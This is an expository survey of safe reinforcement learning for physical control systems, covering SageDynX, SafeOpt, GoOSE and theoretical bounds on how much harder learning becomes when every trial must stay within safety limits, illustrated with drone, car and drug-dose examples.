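Suppose a drone plans to fly low over a hill, where the model is unsure how strongly the air beneath the rotors will push it up. If the drone gets there, it measures this force. If it ends up somewhere else, the true dynamics along the way must have differed from the predicted ones by more than noise could explain. That can happen only where the error bound was wide, so the drone has still taken a measurement where the model was uncertain.

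The proof makes this precise. Let W be the width of the error bound at a given point and η the largest possible noise. The number L limits how much the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step, and M limits how quickly W changes from one state to another. Suppose W stays below some small number ε_c along the whole of the real path. The distance d between the real and predicted paths then satisfies

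d(h+1) ≤ (L + M)·d(h) + ε_c + η.

Both paths start at the same state, so over a plan of H steps the distance stays below S·(ε_c + η), where

S = 1 + (L + M) + … + (L + M)^(H−1).

The width at the real machine's position can therefore be smaller than the width at the predicted position by at most M·S·(ε_c + η). SageDynX requires the predicted path to include a point where W is at least

ε_d = ε_c + M·S·(ε_c + η).

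W on the real path would then be at least ε_c at the corresponding step, which contradicts the assumption. Every such plan therefore yields at least one measurement at a point where W is at least ε_c.

Longer plans need much more uncertain target points to guarantee this. With L = 1, M = 0.1 and no noise, ε_d is 2.6 times ε_c for a 10-step plan and 19 times for a 31-step plan.

Prajapat and colleagues contrast their method, SageDynX, with an earlier one by Soloperto, Müller and Allgöwer, which judges plans by the information they would provide in the worst case. The less is known about the machine, the less informative the data that the earlier method can guarantee. SageDynX needs only one favourable prediction, so it can find useful plans even when the confidence set is large.

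### Learning in finite time

In the basic version of the method, the machine follows a plan to its end in the safe set, updates the model with all the measurements and looks for another informative plan. It stops when no certified policy has a predicted path through a point where W is at least ε_d.

Besides the usual norm bound on each component of the dynamics and a hard limit on the noise, the finite-time theorem depends on these assumptions:

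- The dynamics, the error bound, the reward and the policies all have limited slopes.
- The machine starts in a safe set, where a backup policy can keep it with some margin under every dynamics in the confidence set. This set may grow during learning but never shrinks.
- Within the safe set, a suitable policy can take the machine from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps.
- The information available from n rounds of measurements, multiplied by the squared multiplier on the error bars, grows more slowly than n.

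Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine always stays within its limits and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then, the controller can certify every truly safe policy that stays a margin ε away from the limits and is connected to the already certified policies by a continuous series of such policies. The machine may first have to move to a suitable starting state within the safe set.

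Every round includes a measurement where W is at least ε_c, so the slow growth of the available information limits the number of rounds. The theorem's limit is the largest n for which

n / (βₙ·γₙ) ≤ C / ε_c².

Here βₙ is the squared multiplier on the error bars, γₙ is the most information n rounds could provide, and C depends on the noise and the length of the plans. Halving ε_c therefore raises the limit at least fourfold.

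The margin ε can also be much larger than ε_c. In the example with L = 1, M = 0.1, no noise and 31 steps, the proof guarantees a margin of about 14,000 times ε_c, assuming the policies' inputs change no faster than the state. A margin of 0.1 would then need an ε_c of about 0.000007. If feedback reduces L to 0.8, the multiple drops to about 75, and the limit on the number of rounds for the same margin falls by a factor of more than 30,000.

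Even for a machine with good feedback, the theorem proves that learning will end but gives a poor estimate of when. Noise also sets a lower limit on ε, much as the allowance for draughts kept the command at 0.8 for the drone in the calm room.

### Stopping when the task no longer needs more data

Learning everything that can be learned safely would waste a lot of time. A drone that delivers parcels does not need an accurate model of aerobatics. SageDynX, in full, therefore explores with a task in mind and compares two rewards to decide whether to continue:

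- The optimistic reward is the most that any possibly safe policy could earn under its most favourable dynamics in the confidence set.
- The pessimistic reward is the most that a certified policy is guaranteed to earn. To calculate it, the algorithm predicts the reward with the model's best guess and subtracts an allowance for how far the real path could stray from the prediction.

If the two rewards differ by 5 points, the certified policy is at most 5 points worse than the best safe policy, even if the model is still very inaccurate in places that don't matter for the task.

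If the reward for the drone between two walls is the size of the command, the two rewards are the last two columns of the table. They differ by 0.675 after the first trial, 0.273 after the second and 0.233 after the third. If the designer accepts a loss of 0.25, the drone can stop after three trials. Its actual loss is about 0.1, since the best truly safe command is 0.9. If the designer accepts a loss of only 0.2, the test never succeeds in a calm room, because the difference tends to 0.229.

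Now suppose a command of 0.6 is best for the task and the reward doesn't depend on b. The drone can stop after one trial because 0.6 is already certified, even though b could still be anywhere between 0.667 and 1.333.

While the two rewards are too far apart, the algorithm looks for a certified plan that would provide an informative measurement and also serve the task, for instance by staying close to the optimistic path. It follows the plan until it has taken such a measurement, then updates the model and plans again from the machine's current state. The machine always has a certified way back to the safe set but rarely has to use it. It returns only if the algorithm finds no informative plan from the current state, or when learning is complete. The algorithm uses the two rewards only to decide when to stop, so it can save computing time by calculating them only occasionally.

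A second theorem covers this version and also assumes that the model is already accurate to within ε_c inside the safe set. It guarantees that the machine stays within its limits, stops exploring within the same number of rounds as before, and ends up with a policy whose reward is close to that of the best policy that is truly safe with margin ε, again among those connected to the certified ones. This performance guarantee covers only a finite number of steps, as Prajapat and colleagues point out, so a controller that runs indefinitely would need a different proof.

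### The drone and car experiments

All the experiments with SageDynX were simulations. In one, a drone with six state components and two thrust commands followed a heart-shaped path while aerodynamic forces disturbed it. In another, a car with four state components followed an elliptical path roughly along the middle of a track. The experiments ran each task with 10 random seeds and compared SageDynX with two alternatives. One never updated its model beyond the initial data. The other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before trying to follow the path.

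Regret here is the distance, added up over time, from the position of a simulated controller that knew the exact dynamics. In both tasks, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative. It strayed from the best path at first to gather data and then followed it closely. The experimenters saw no violations of the limits.

The comparison with the two-stage method mainly shows how much exploring without regard to the task adds to the regret. The experimenters fixed the length of its first stage in advance, and the regret includes every step of that stage. The comparison with the controller that didn't learn shows that the initial data were not enough. In a further test with a pendulum, the controller that didn't learn avoided high speeds to stay safe, so it strayed far from the best path.

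The initial data made the drone's task easier, though. They formed a 256-point grid across the whole permitted range, with two values for each state component and input. A real drone that could fly safely only near hover would not have such data. The drone model also had only 21 adjustable features, and the car model only 9, so measurements in one place could improve predictions elsewhere. A squared-exponential Gaussian process would have needed data from more places.

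The simulations didn't follow the safety theory exactly either. The drone and car controllers checked their plans against 15 sampled dynamics instead of the whole confidence set. The theory requires extra margins around the limits to make up for using samples, but the experiments left these out and used enough samples for good coverage. The controllers also planned fixed input sequences instead of feedback policies. The lack of violations is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

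Planning the car's inputs was fast enough for real use. It took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, within the car's 60-millisecond time step.

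## Where safe learning stops short

A learner can have correct error bars, never break a limit, and still miss good policies that are safe. The loss was small for the drone between two walls, which stopped at a command of 0.8 when 0.9 was safe, but it can be much larger.

Suppose an engineer wants to tune one setting, z, of a drone's controller. The safety margin is the drone's distance in metres from the nearest wall at the closest point of a test flight. Unknown to the engineer, it is

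margin(z) = 0.1 + 0.5·|z − 2|.

The margin is at least 0.1 metres everywhere, so every setting is safe. The learner knows only that z = 0 is safe and that the margin changes by at most 1 metre per unit of z. Its distance sensor has a fixed offset somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1 metres, which averaging over repeated flights doesn't remove.

Suppose the offset happens to be zero. At z = 0 the sensor reads 1.1, so the margin there is at least 1.0, and the learner can certify every setting up to 1. At z = 1 the sensor reads 0.6, so the margin is at least 0.5, and the certified range grows to 1.5. Each flight at the edge of the certified range extends it by half the remaining distance to 2. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a sensor whose offset can't exceed 0.05.

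| Flight | Certified up to, offset limit 0.1 | Certified up to, offset limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.575 |
| 3 | 1.750 | 1.838 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.969 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 2.034 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.920 |

With the better sensor, the learner passes a setting of 2 on the fifth flight. The margin grows again beyond 2, so the steps get longer, and the learner certifies settings past 4 on the twelfth flight. With the worse sensor, it never passes 2, even after a million flights.

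A second drone, with margin 0.5·(2 − z), shows why. Up to z = 2 its margin is 0.1 less than the first drone's, so with an offset of 0.1 its sensor would give the same readings. But this drone hits the wall at every setting above 2. The learner can't tell which drone it has, so it can certify only settings that are safe for both. If the offset can't exceed 0.05, the readings rule out the second drone.

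Knowing the slope more precisely wouldn't take the learner any further. The second drone's margin changes by only 0.5 per unit, so a learner that knew this tighter limit would certify everything up to 2 after one flight and then stop. A looser limit shortens the steps but doesn't change the stopping point. In SafeOpt, an overcautious norm bound does more harm because it also widens the error bars.

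### Safe settings beyond a gap

The general rule is that a learner can move from a certified setting z to a new setting z′ if

margin(z) − ε − L·|z′ − z| ≥ 0,

where ε is the accuracy of its measurements and L is the slope limit. The reachable set contains everything the learner can certify by applying this rule again and again. Berkenkamp proves that after finitely many trials, SafeOpt recommends a setting whose performance is within ε of the best in the reachable set. The theorem promises nothing about settings outside it. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, accept this as the price of safety and aim only for the best setting that a robot can safely reach from its initial safe set.

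*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* applies the same rule but replaces L with the norm and uses a distance derived from the kernel. If a machine has several constraints, a new setting must pass the test for each one, but each test can rely on a different certified setting.

The rule can't jump over unsafe settings. If it certifies z′, it also certifies everything between z and z′, because those settings are closer to z. With correct values of ε and L, no unsafe setting passes the test, so the learner stops at the near edge of the gap. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling sound oscillations driven by heat, demonstrates this with SafeOpt on a function that is safe from 0.5 to 9 and again from 12.5 to 15. SafeOpt was searching for the lowest value, which is at 14. It started in the left-hand region and found the best point there, but never found the one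 at 14. It could have done so if its initial safe set had included a few settings near 14.

Policies can be out of reach in the same way. Prajapat and colleagues note that a learner can't discover a disconnected group of safe policies without running possibly unsafe ones, so they exclude such groups from their guarantee. Whether a group counts as disconnected depends partly on how accurate the learner is. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires policies to stay a certain distance inside the limit and points out that reducing this distance can merge separate regions. The better sensor merged them for the drone at z = 2, but no sensor would do so for the function in *BOATS*, because the settings between 9 and 12.5 are actually unsafe.

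However, a learner can sometimes get information about settings on the other side of a gap from the settings it already knows are safe. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car merging at an intersection. The car can drive slowly and let the traffic pass, or accelerate hard and merge ahead of it, but a collision-avoidance module blocks everything in between. In the paper's model, the safety cost of an action is a weighted sum of known features, and only the weights are unknown. The car first tries random actions very close to one it knows is safe. These trials provide information about the weights, which also determine the safety cost of hard acceleration. The learner can therefore certify actions on the far side of the gap without trying anything inside it. In a simulation of the merging task,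 regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes.

A learner can also reach a separate safe region by trying an uncertified setting and stopping in time. *GoSafe* (2021) first explores the connected safe region, then searches the whole range of settings for other safe regions. It starts these experiments only from states it knows to be safe, and interrupts them when necessary. The untried setting is not a certified policy on its own, but using it and switching to the backup in time can be one, if the learner knows which states the backup can still handle. The global search comes second because a learner that started with it would know few safe states and would have to interrupt many experiments.

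### When no algorithm can succeed

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove that no algorithm can get past some obstacles of this kind. Their learner chooses an action a in every round. The action is safe if f(a) ≤ 0, where f is an unknown member of a known family of functions. After each round the learner receives f(a) plus normally distributed noise. Every action also has a fixed, known loss. The learner must guarantee, with high probability, that all its actions are safe, whichever member of the family f is.

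Suppose there is a set P of actions, including all those known to be safe at the start, for which the following premises hold:

1. Every action in P is safe. The proof can therefore give the learner P as its initial safe set, which only makes the learner's task easier.
2. Even exact knowledge of f on all of P certifies nothing outside P. For every outside action, some function in the family agrees with the true f everywhere on P but makes that action unsafe.
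3. Every action in P loses at least c more per round than the best safe action.

Under these premises, the learner's regret after T rounds is at least c·T. The learner has to begin inside P. By measuring there, it can at best learn f exactly on P, and by the second premise even that is not enough to certify any action outside P as safe. It therefore stays in P and loses at least c in every round.

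The drone with the offset sensor does not meet the second premise, because its problem is the sensor. If the learner knew the margin exactly up to z = 2, it would know that 0.1 metres remained there and could certify settings up to 2.1. A function like the one in *BOATS* meets the premise if the learner knows only a slope limit. The margin falls to zero at 9, and as far as measurements to the left of 9 can show, it could stay below zero all the way to 15.

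The guarantee has to cover every function in the family, even very improbable ones. The theorem doesn't rule out that a designer could leave P if they can put probabilities on these functions and accept a small risk of a violation, as Moldovan and Abbeel do for their Mars rover.

The obstacle can appear even when the unknown function is simple. In one of Sridharan and Yoo's examples, f(a) is the inner product of a with an unknown vector of length at most 1, and the only action known to be safe is a = 0. Since f(0) is zero for every such vector, the learner gains no information by repeating that action. If the learner starts with a small ball of safe actions around zero and the safety limit is positive, linear constraints become learnable. For linear losses, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Halving both the ball's radius and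 the limit doubles the regret bound.

A further theorem gives a condition under which a set P with the three properties must exist. It uses the extra loss of the certified action in each round, compared with the action the learner would prefer if it could trust its most favourable constraint function, minus an information term proportional to how much the remaining functions disagree about the certified action. P exists if no way of choosing certified actions brings the long-run average of this difference down to zero. The proof builds P by repeatedly running the certified action the remaining functions disagree about most. When nothing is left to learn, P consists of every action certified along the way. The theorem assumes that the family of functions isn't too rich and that unsafe actions have the same loss as the best safe one.

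The result depends on requiring safety in every round. If only the total of f over all rounds has to grow more slowly than T, the learner can try any action that might be safe. Sridharan and Yoo show that it then achieves low regret without any condition on the balance between loss and information. For example, a learner that knows only that a = 0 is safe can try another action and measure the result.

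### Two traps with three policies

The theorem concerns learners that have exhausted their certified actions. Berkenkamp describes two small problems in which the learner's rule for choosing trials causes the trouble. Each has three policies, with the following roles:

| Policy | When the target is unlearnable | When the target is learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Target: highest reward, not certified | Unsafe, but no certified policy can show this | Safe |
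| Probe: certified, low reward | Each run reveals a little about the target, but never enough | One run certifies the target |
| Routine: certified, higher reward than the probe | Best safe policy | Safe, but worse than the target |

Consider a learner that always investigates the most attractive policy that might be safe, which here is the unlearnable target. It can't run the target, so it runs the probe, which resembles the target. Suppose the probe's safety margin is 0.3 and the two margins differ by at most 0.5. Even an exact value for the probe's margin would leave the target's anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8. If each measurement of the probe has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, two standard errors come to 0.2 after one run and 0.02 after 100, and the 101st run reduces this by another 0.0001. Because every run still reduces the uncertainty slightly, the learner keeps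 running the probe and never switches to the routine policy, which is the best policy it can safely run.

The learner can't wait for proof that the target is unsafe because, as Berkenkamp notes, the target might be safe by a tiny margin. Confirming that would require knowing the dynamics to arbitrary precision, which is generally impossible with noise or takes exponentially many measurements.

A learner that considers only certified policies and runs the best of them avoids this trap by choosing the routine policy at once. But when the target is learnable, the same rule is a mistake. Suppose the target earns 10 per round, the routine policy 5 and the probe −20. The learner runs the routine policy in every round, because the probe looks much worse and the routine policy provides no data about the target. After 1,000 rounds it has earned 5,000. A learner that ran the probe once and the target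 999 times would have earned 9,970. Running the probe first earns more in total whenever there are more than six rounds.

The same problem can arise in ordinary exploration, but there the learner can run the target policy and see what happens. Under safety constraints, it isn't yet allowed to run the target, so to get there it must deliberately run a policy that it knows to be poor. Adding worst-case safety constraints to a good exploration algorithm can therefore remove its guarantee of finding the best policy.

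At the start, the learner may be unable to distinguish the two problems, because both offer an attractive target that it can't certify and a poor policy that would yield informative data. Running the poor policy to collect that data is right in one problem but wasteful in the other if it goes on too long.

### Correcting an unsafe learner's actions

A popular design puts a filter between an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and the machine. The algorithm proposes actions without regard to safety, and the filter replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Berkenkamp points out that this design still has the problem of the unlearnable target. The algorithm proposes the target because of its high reward, and the filter substitutes the probe, which is the nearest certified policy. Because the algorithm has no information about the constraint, it proposes the target again in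 the next round, and the machine runs the probe indefinitely. Koller and colleagues' machine on the integers got stuck at 0 in much the same way, even though a higher safe reward was one step away.

Correction works better when the corrected action provides exactly the information the learner needs about the original one. For example, Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm for linear constraints scales the desired action down until it is certified safe. If the limit is B and the possible constraint values at the desired action span a width of Δ, a scaling factor of B/(B + Δ) is always small enough.

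For the one-number drone with b between 0.5 and 3, the limit on b·u is 0.9 and the most optimistic command is 1.8. At that command, b·u could be anywhere from 0.9 to 5.4, a span of 4.5. The factor is 0.9/5.4, or one sixth, which reduces the command to 0.3. This is the largest command certified at the start, and running it narrows the range of b, and therefore the range of b·u at every other command. Measuring the probe cannot determine the unlearnable target's margin in this way, because the two margins can differ by up to 0.5 however precise the measurement is.

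### Giving up on a target

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, repair the filter by letting it reject a proposal for good. Their method, GoOSE, works with any existing learning algorithm that ignores safety:

1. The algorithm proposes a decision from a list of those that the learner might eventually be able to certify.
2. If the proposal is already certified, the machine carries it out.
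3. If not, GoOSE takes measurements at certified decisions that could show the proposal to be safe.
4. If even favourable values of these measurements couldn't certify the proposal, GoOSE removes it from the list and asks for another.

In the example of the unlearnable target, suppose the first run of the probe gives a reading of 0.3. The probe's margin is then at most about 0.5. The target's margin may be up to 0.5 lower, and GoOSE also subtracts a tolerance ε, say 0.05, because it learns the constraint only to that accuracy. The result is −0.05, so GoOSE drops the target after a single run. This shows only that the probe can't certify the target to the chosen accuracy. The target may still be safe, which keeps the optimistic reward high, so SageDynX's comparison of two rewards would not end the trials here by itself.

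GoOSE also avoids some of the waste in SafeOpt-type methods, which try to map the whole edge of the safe region even if the best setting is well inside it. Turchetta and colleagues report that GoOSE needed considerably less data in experiments. However, it may give up on settings that are safe. With a tolerance of 0.15, it could reject every setting above 2 in the drone example, although all of them are safe.

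GoOSE's guarantee applies to a finite list of decisions, all of which the algorithm can work through in the worst case. Berkenkamp proposes a similar scheme for continuous states and inputs. The scheme plans optimistically, checks whether the plan is certified and, if not, runs a safe trial to learn about the plan. Only certified policies run, so the scheme is safe. But Berkenkamp could not bound how often the safety check would reject the plan, and so could not show that regret stays low.

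### Running a poor policy on purpose

When the target is learnable, the remedy is to run the probe, but it is difficult to make the learner do this without making it explore forever. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes how two simple rules fail. A learner that aims only to expand the safe region keeps sampling near the border, even after the border can no longer move, and turns to the interior only once the uncertainty at the border is very low. A learner that aims only to find the best setting stops expanding the region as soon as that setting no longer seems likely to be near the border. The paper's algorithm alternates between the two aims, and the paper proves that, with high probability, it eventually learns about the best safely reachable setting.

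*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires informative trials during exploration. In each episode, the learner picks the certified policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted path has at least a minimum total uncertainty. The requirement doesn't affect the choice if the certified policy with the highest predicted reward already meets that minimum. If no certified policy meets it, exploration ends, and the learner drops the requirement and runs the best certified policy.

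This rule handles both of the three-policy problems. If the target is learnable, the routine policy becomes too familiar to meet the minimum, so the learner has to run the probe, and doing so certifies the target. If the target is unlearnable, the probe soon becomes too familiar as well. No certified policy then meets the minimum, and the learner settles on the routine one.

The minimum must be low enough that the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter. In the paper's theorem, the minimum is proportional to the loss of reward the designer will accept, and halving that loss at least quadruples the bound on the number of episodes. The rule also counts all uncertainty along the path, even when it has no bearing on finding a better policy, so it can force poor trials that turn out to be useless for the task.

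A test on a simulated pendulum, which had to swing up from hanging, compared this rule with an algorithm that explores for the first three or five episodes regardless of reward and then stops. Over five random seeds, the algorithm with the minimum-uncertainty rule reached a near-optimal policy sooner. The rule made little difference in the first episode, when almost any policy is informative. Setting the minimum higher than the theory suggests could even speed up learning. However, the theorem guarantees near-optimal performance only among policies connected to the initial safe ones. A safe policy separated from these by a gap needs something more, such as earlier data from the far side.

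## Is learning safely harder than learning or staying safe alone?

A safe learner may never reach some good policies, and it may have to run poor ones on purpose to reach others. It is tempting to conclude that safety always makes learning harder, by an argument like this:

1. During learning, the controller may run only certified policies.
2. To certify a policy, the controller needs an accurate dynamics model.
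3. The model becomes accurate only through data from policies that the controller has run.
4. Learning safely is therefore harder than learning without a constraint, and harder than keeping a constraint with a known model.

The first three statements describe a circular dependency, but the controller may work through it quickly. For example, the drone between two walls made almost all its progress in three trials. Statement (4) therefore needs more support than the circular dependency provides.

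"Harder" can also mean at least four things. Safe learning might need more data, so that the learner runs more trials or loses more performance while learning. It might need more computation. It might need stronger assumptions, so someone has to know more about the machine beforehand. Or the learner might end up with a worse policy, however long it runs. Most of the theorems are about the first of these, the need for more data.

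### Limits that help and limits that hurt

Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, point out that an unconstrained problem is a constrained problem whose limits are too loose to matter. So across all systems, the worst case for a safe learner is at least as bad as the worst case for an unconstrained one. On an individual system, though, adding a limit can make learning harder or easier, because regret compares the learner with the best policy the limits allow, and a new limit can change which policy that is.

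Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, construct machines for which learning safely is much harder than learning or staying safe alone. The machine begins each run by choosing a branch. Every safe branch leads to a state with a reward of 1 per step with a probability of one half or very slightly more, and otherwise to a state with no reward. Another action leads to an unsafe state that reliably gives a reward of a little more than one half.

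Suppose learning lasts T = 1,000,000 steps. In one version of the construction, ignoring constants, the safe branches differ by about 0.001 and the unsafe state beats them by about 0.03. A learner without the safety constraint soon settles on the unsafe state, and its regret is on the order of T^(1/4), or about 32. A learner that must avoid this state has to find the best of many nearly equal branches, and its regret is on the order of √T, or 1,000.

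This result supports (4) but not the argument for it. The learner in the theorem doesn't have to certify anything, and in this version it may visit the unsafe state about a thousand times. Its task would be just as hard if it knew from the start which state was unsafe. The constraint makes learning harder because it removes the obvious best choice and leaves options that are almost equally good.

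A constraint can also remove a near-tie between options. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that must find the best option that meets a limit, and may try unsafe options along the way. The paper's bound on the number of trials has one term for showing which options are safe and another for showing which are worse than the best safe one. The learner needs only one of these reasons to reject an option, so it can use whichever is easier to establish.

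Suppose two options differ in value by 0.01, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Telling them apart takes about 10,000 trials (1/0.01²), again ignoring constants. But if the second option exceeds the safety limit by 0.5, about four trials (1/0.5²) are enough to reject it, and the learner no longer needs to know which option has the higher value.

### The cost of finding the limit

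*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) adds the requirement that every trial be safe. Its example is a drug study. For each patient, the experimenter picks a drug i and a dose a, then measures an effect a·θᵢ and a side effect a·μᵢ, both with noise. The true side effect must not exceed a known limit γ, but θᵢ and μᵢ are unknown for every drug. The aim is to find the drug that works best at its own highest safe dose, using as few patients as possible. Statisticians call this kind of task best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines.

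Let the noise be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let δ be the accepted probability of naming the wrong drug. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the drugs have no maximum dose apart from the safety limit, the expected number of patients is at least

(2/3) · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ (1 + θ*²/μ*² + θᵢ²/μᵢ²) / Δᵢ².

The sum runs over all drugs except the best one, marked by the star. Δᵢ is the difference in effect between the best drug and drug i, each at its highest safe dose. The 1 in the brackets comes from the ordinary task of showing that one drug is worse than another. The other two terms come from finding where the safe doses end.

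The number of extra patients needed depends on how large the safety limit γ is relative to the noise. A drug's effect at its highest safe dose is γ·θᵢ/μᵢ, so each ratio θᵢ/μᵢ equals that effect divided by γ. For two drugs whose best safe effects are 1 and 0.9, with δ at 5 per cent, the bound without the extra patients is 141. The full bound is 397 patients if γ is 1, and 1,165 if γ is 0.5.

The bound holds even if the experimenter is told in advance which doses they may use, as long as they aren't told that these are exactly the safe ones. They still have to locate the limit because it determines which drug is best, so the bound isn't due to having to certify doses.

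The algorithm of Wang and colleagues works without such help. It starts from a low dose known to be safe and certifies every larger dose before using it. Even so, it needs no more patients than the bound, apart from constant and logarithmic factors and some terms that don't depend on how similar the drugs are. If the drugs are nearly equal, the study has to be long anyway, so certifying the doses adds little to its length.

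A very low starting dose makes learning only slightly harder. If early measurements show that the side effect is at most a tenth of the limit, the experimenter can raise the dose tenfold, even if the side effect is too small to measure accurately. A low limit could matter more, because the algorithm's guarantee includes a term that grows as 1/γ⁸, although the lower bound contains no such term.

The quick increase in dose relies on the side effect being proportional to the dose. For side effects known only to rise with the dose at a limited rate, Wang and colleagues had to let the experimenter exceed the safety limit by a small tolerance to guarantee that the algorithm would find the best drug.

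### Starting close to the limit

A dose near zero leaves plenty of room below the limit. A learner whose only known safe policy is already close to the limit is in a worse position, and *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) measures how much worse. The learner runs K episodes of H steps each. The reward for each step is known and lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities of moving from state to state and the safety value of each move are weighted sums of d known features with unknown weights. Every move must keep its safety value below a limit.

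The learner knows one safe way of acting at the start. Its slack is the distance between the limit and the safety value of this known behaviour at its tightest step, minus an allowance for chance differences in where an action leads. Shi and colleagues' lower bound on the regret of any safe algorithm is the larger of

d·H·√K / (16√2) and H / (24·slack²).

The first number applies even without a safety constraint, and the second is what the constraint adds. For episodes of 10 steps, the second number is 42 if the slack is 0.1 and 167 if the slack is 0.05, while a whole episode can earn at most 10. The second number doesn't grow with the number of episodes. With five features, the first number is 221 after 10,000 episodes and 2,210 after a million, so in a long run it makes up most of the bound.

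An inverse-square dependence on the slack makes sense because the slack limits how far the learner can move from its known safe action towards a more rewarding one. If the learner can move only half as far, the difference it is trying to measure is half as large, so it needs four times as many trials against the same noise.

The published proof is less convincing than this calculation. It compares two machines that differ in one rewarding action, which is unsafe on the first machine and safe on the second. The proof counts how often the learner must try that action on the first machine to tell the two apart. But a learner that satisfies the constraint may never try it there. The inverse square is plausible, and the proof builds on an earlier lower bound for a simpler constrained problem, but it doesn't establish the inverse square for learners that are always safe.

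The upper bound is less favourable to the safe learner. The regret of Shi and colleagues' algorithm is at most of the order of d·H³·√(d·K)/slack, compared with d·H²·√K for the best earlier result without a constraint. The slack divides the whole expression, so halving it doubles the bound however long learning lasts. Starting with little slack could therefore add a single fixed amount of regret, as in the lower bound, or multiply the regret throughout learning.

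### Exploring safely at little extra cost

Some results point the other way. In reward-free exploration, the learner explores before it knows its task. It then receives a reward function and must produce a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data. A safety constraint would seem especially harmful here, since any action the learner has to avoid might turn out to matter for the task.

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, nevertheless found that the constraint adds little. For a machine with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the best earlier method without a constraint needed of the order of H·S²·A/ε² episodes to get within ε of the optimum. The safe learner of Huang and colleagues needs at most of the order of

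(H·S²·A / m²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²).

The learner has a baseline policy whose expected cost per episode is at least κ below the limit. The margin m is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. With an accuracy ε of 0.01 and a κ of 0.1, the term for the baseline adds only 1 per cent. The factor 1/m² can be much larger. If an episode can cost at most 1, the factor is 4 for a margin of 0.5 and 100 for a margin of 0.1. The claim in the title treats the margin as a constant. If the later task has its own constraint, the bound on the main term grows by a further factor of the same kind.

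Safety adds little difficulty here because the constraint limits an average. Suppose the expected cost per episode must not exceed 0.1 and the baseline policy costs 0.05. The learner can then run even a policy that costs the maximum of 1 in about one episode in 19, chosen at random, and run the baseline in the rest, because the average is still 0.1. Any policy can be mixed with the baseline in this way. The proof uses such mixtures to show that if the learner is nearly certain about everything it is allowed to run, it can't be very uncertain about any other policy.

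This doesn't help a drone that must never hit a wall, because an untried policy that crashes the drone would do so in one flight out of 19.

Xiong and colleagues study the same task but count violations more strictly. They add up the violations at every step, and a safe step can't make up for an unsafe one. Apart from a common factor, their learner needs on the order of H⁴·S·A/ε² + S²·A·H²/ε episodes. The first term matches an earlier algorithm without a constraint, and with 100 states, 20 steps and an ε of 0.1, the second term adds 2.5 per cent. But the learner may break the limit while exploring, as long as the total violation grows no faster than about √(S·T), where T is the total number of steps.

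The algorithm SageDynX makes no such allowance, since it must stay within its limits at every step. Its bound on the number of rounds is still close to a bound for learning without safety limits. Prajapat and colleagues use a known result about bandits to derive a lower bound on the data needed to learn the dynamics. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy payoff, and in this case it may pick any option. With the squared-exponential kernel, SageDynX's bound matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors in the state dimension. The gap is larger with Matérn kernels.

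The near-match applies to the accuracy of individual measurements, but a certificate requires accurate predictions over a whole plan. If the dynamics amplify errors, the measurements must become exponentially more accurate as plans get longer. In the earlier noise-free example, doubling the plan from 31 to 62 steps raises the ratio of a target point's uncertainty to the guaranteed measurement's uncertainty from 19 to 368. Keeping the same threshold for target points would require measurements about 19 times as accurate and raise the bound on the number of rounds at least 370-fold.

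Part of this exponential growth comes from predicting far ahead, which a free learner may also want to do. A free learner can act on a poor forecast and correct it afterwards, but a safe learner has to reject the plan. Feedback that makes errors shrink removes the exponential growth for both.

SageDynX also has less to learn than the free learner, because it needs to learn only as much about the dynamics as its connected safe policies can reveal. The near-match therefore gives no information about the value of the policies SageDynX leaves out.

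### When the limit itself supplies the excitation

Schiffer and Janson found a case where a constraint improves the data. Their machine has one state,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t),

where a and b are unknown and the noise w has an average of zero and a known distribution. Each step costs q·x² + r·u², so the controller should stay near zero without using much input. The constraint is that the expected next state, a·x + b·u, must lie between two limits. If the noise is bounded, this is equivalent to a hard limit on the state itself. With normally distributed noise, a controller can keep only the limit on the expected state.

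Without the constraint, the lowest achievable regret over T steps grows as √T. Earlier algorithms for the constrained problem had regret of order T^(2/3), and only for bounded noise. Schiffer and Janson's algorithm reduces this to √T, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, regret over a million steps falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

They compare their algorithm with the best truncated linear controller. Such a controller applies u = −K·x as long as the expected next state stays within the limits. If this input would take the expected next state past the upper limit D, the controller instead applies

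u = (D − a·x)/b,

which puts the expected next state exactly at D. It does the same at the lower limit.

Suppose a = b = 1, K = 0.4, and the limits are −0.6 and 0.6. At x = 1, the controller applies −0.4, and the expected next state is 0.6. At x = 2, the linear rule would apply −0.8 and give an expected next state of 1.2, so the controller applies −1.4 instead, which gives 0.6.

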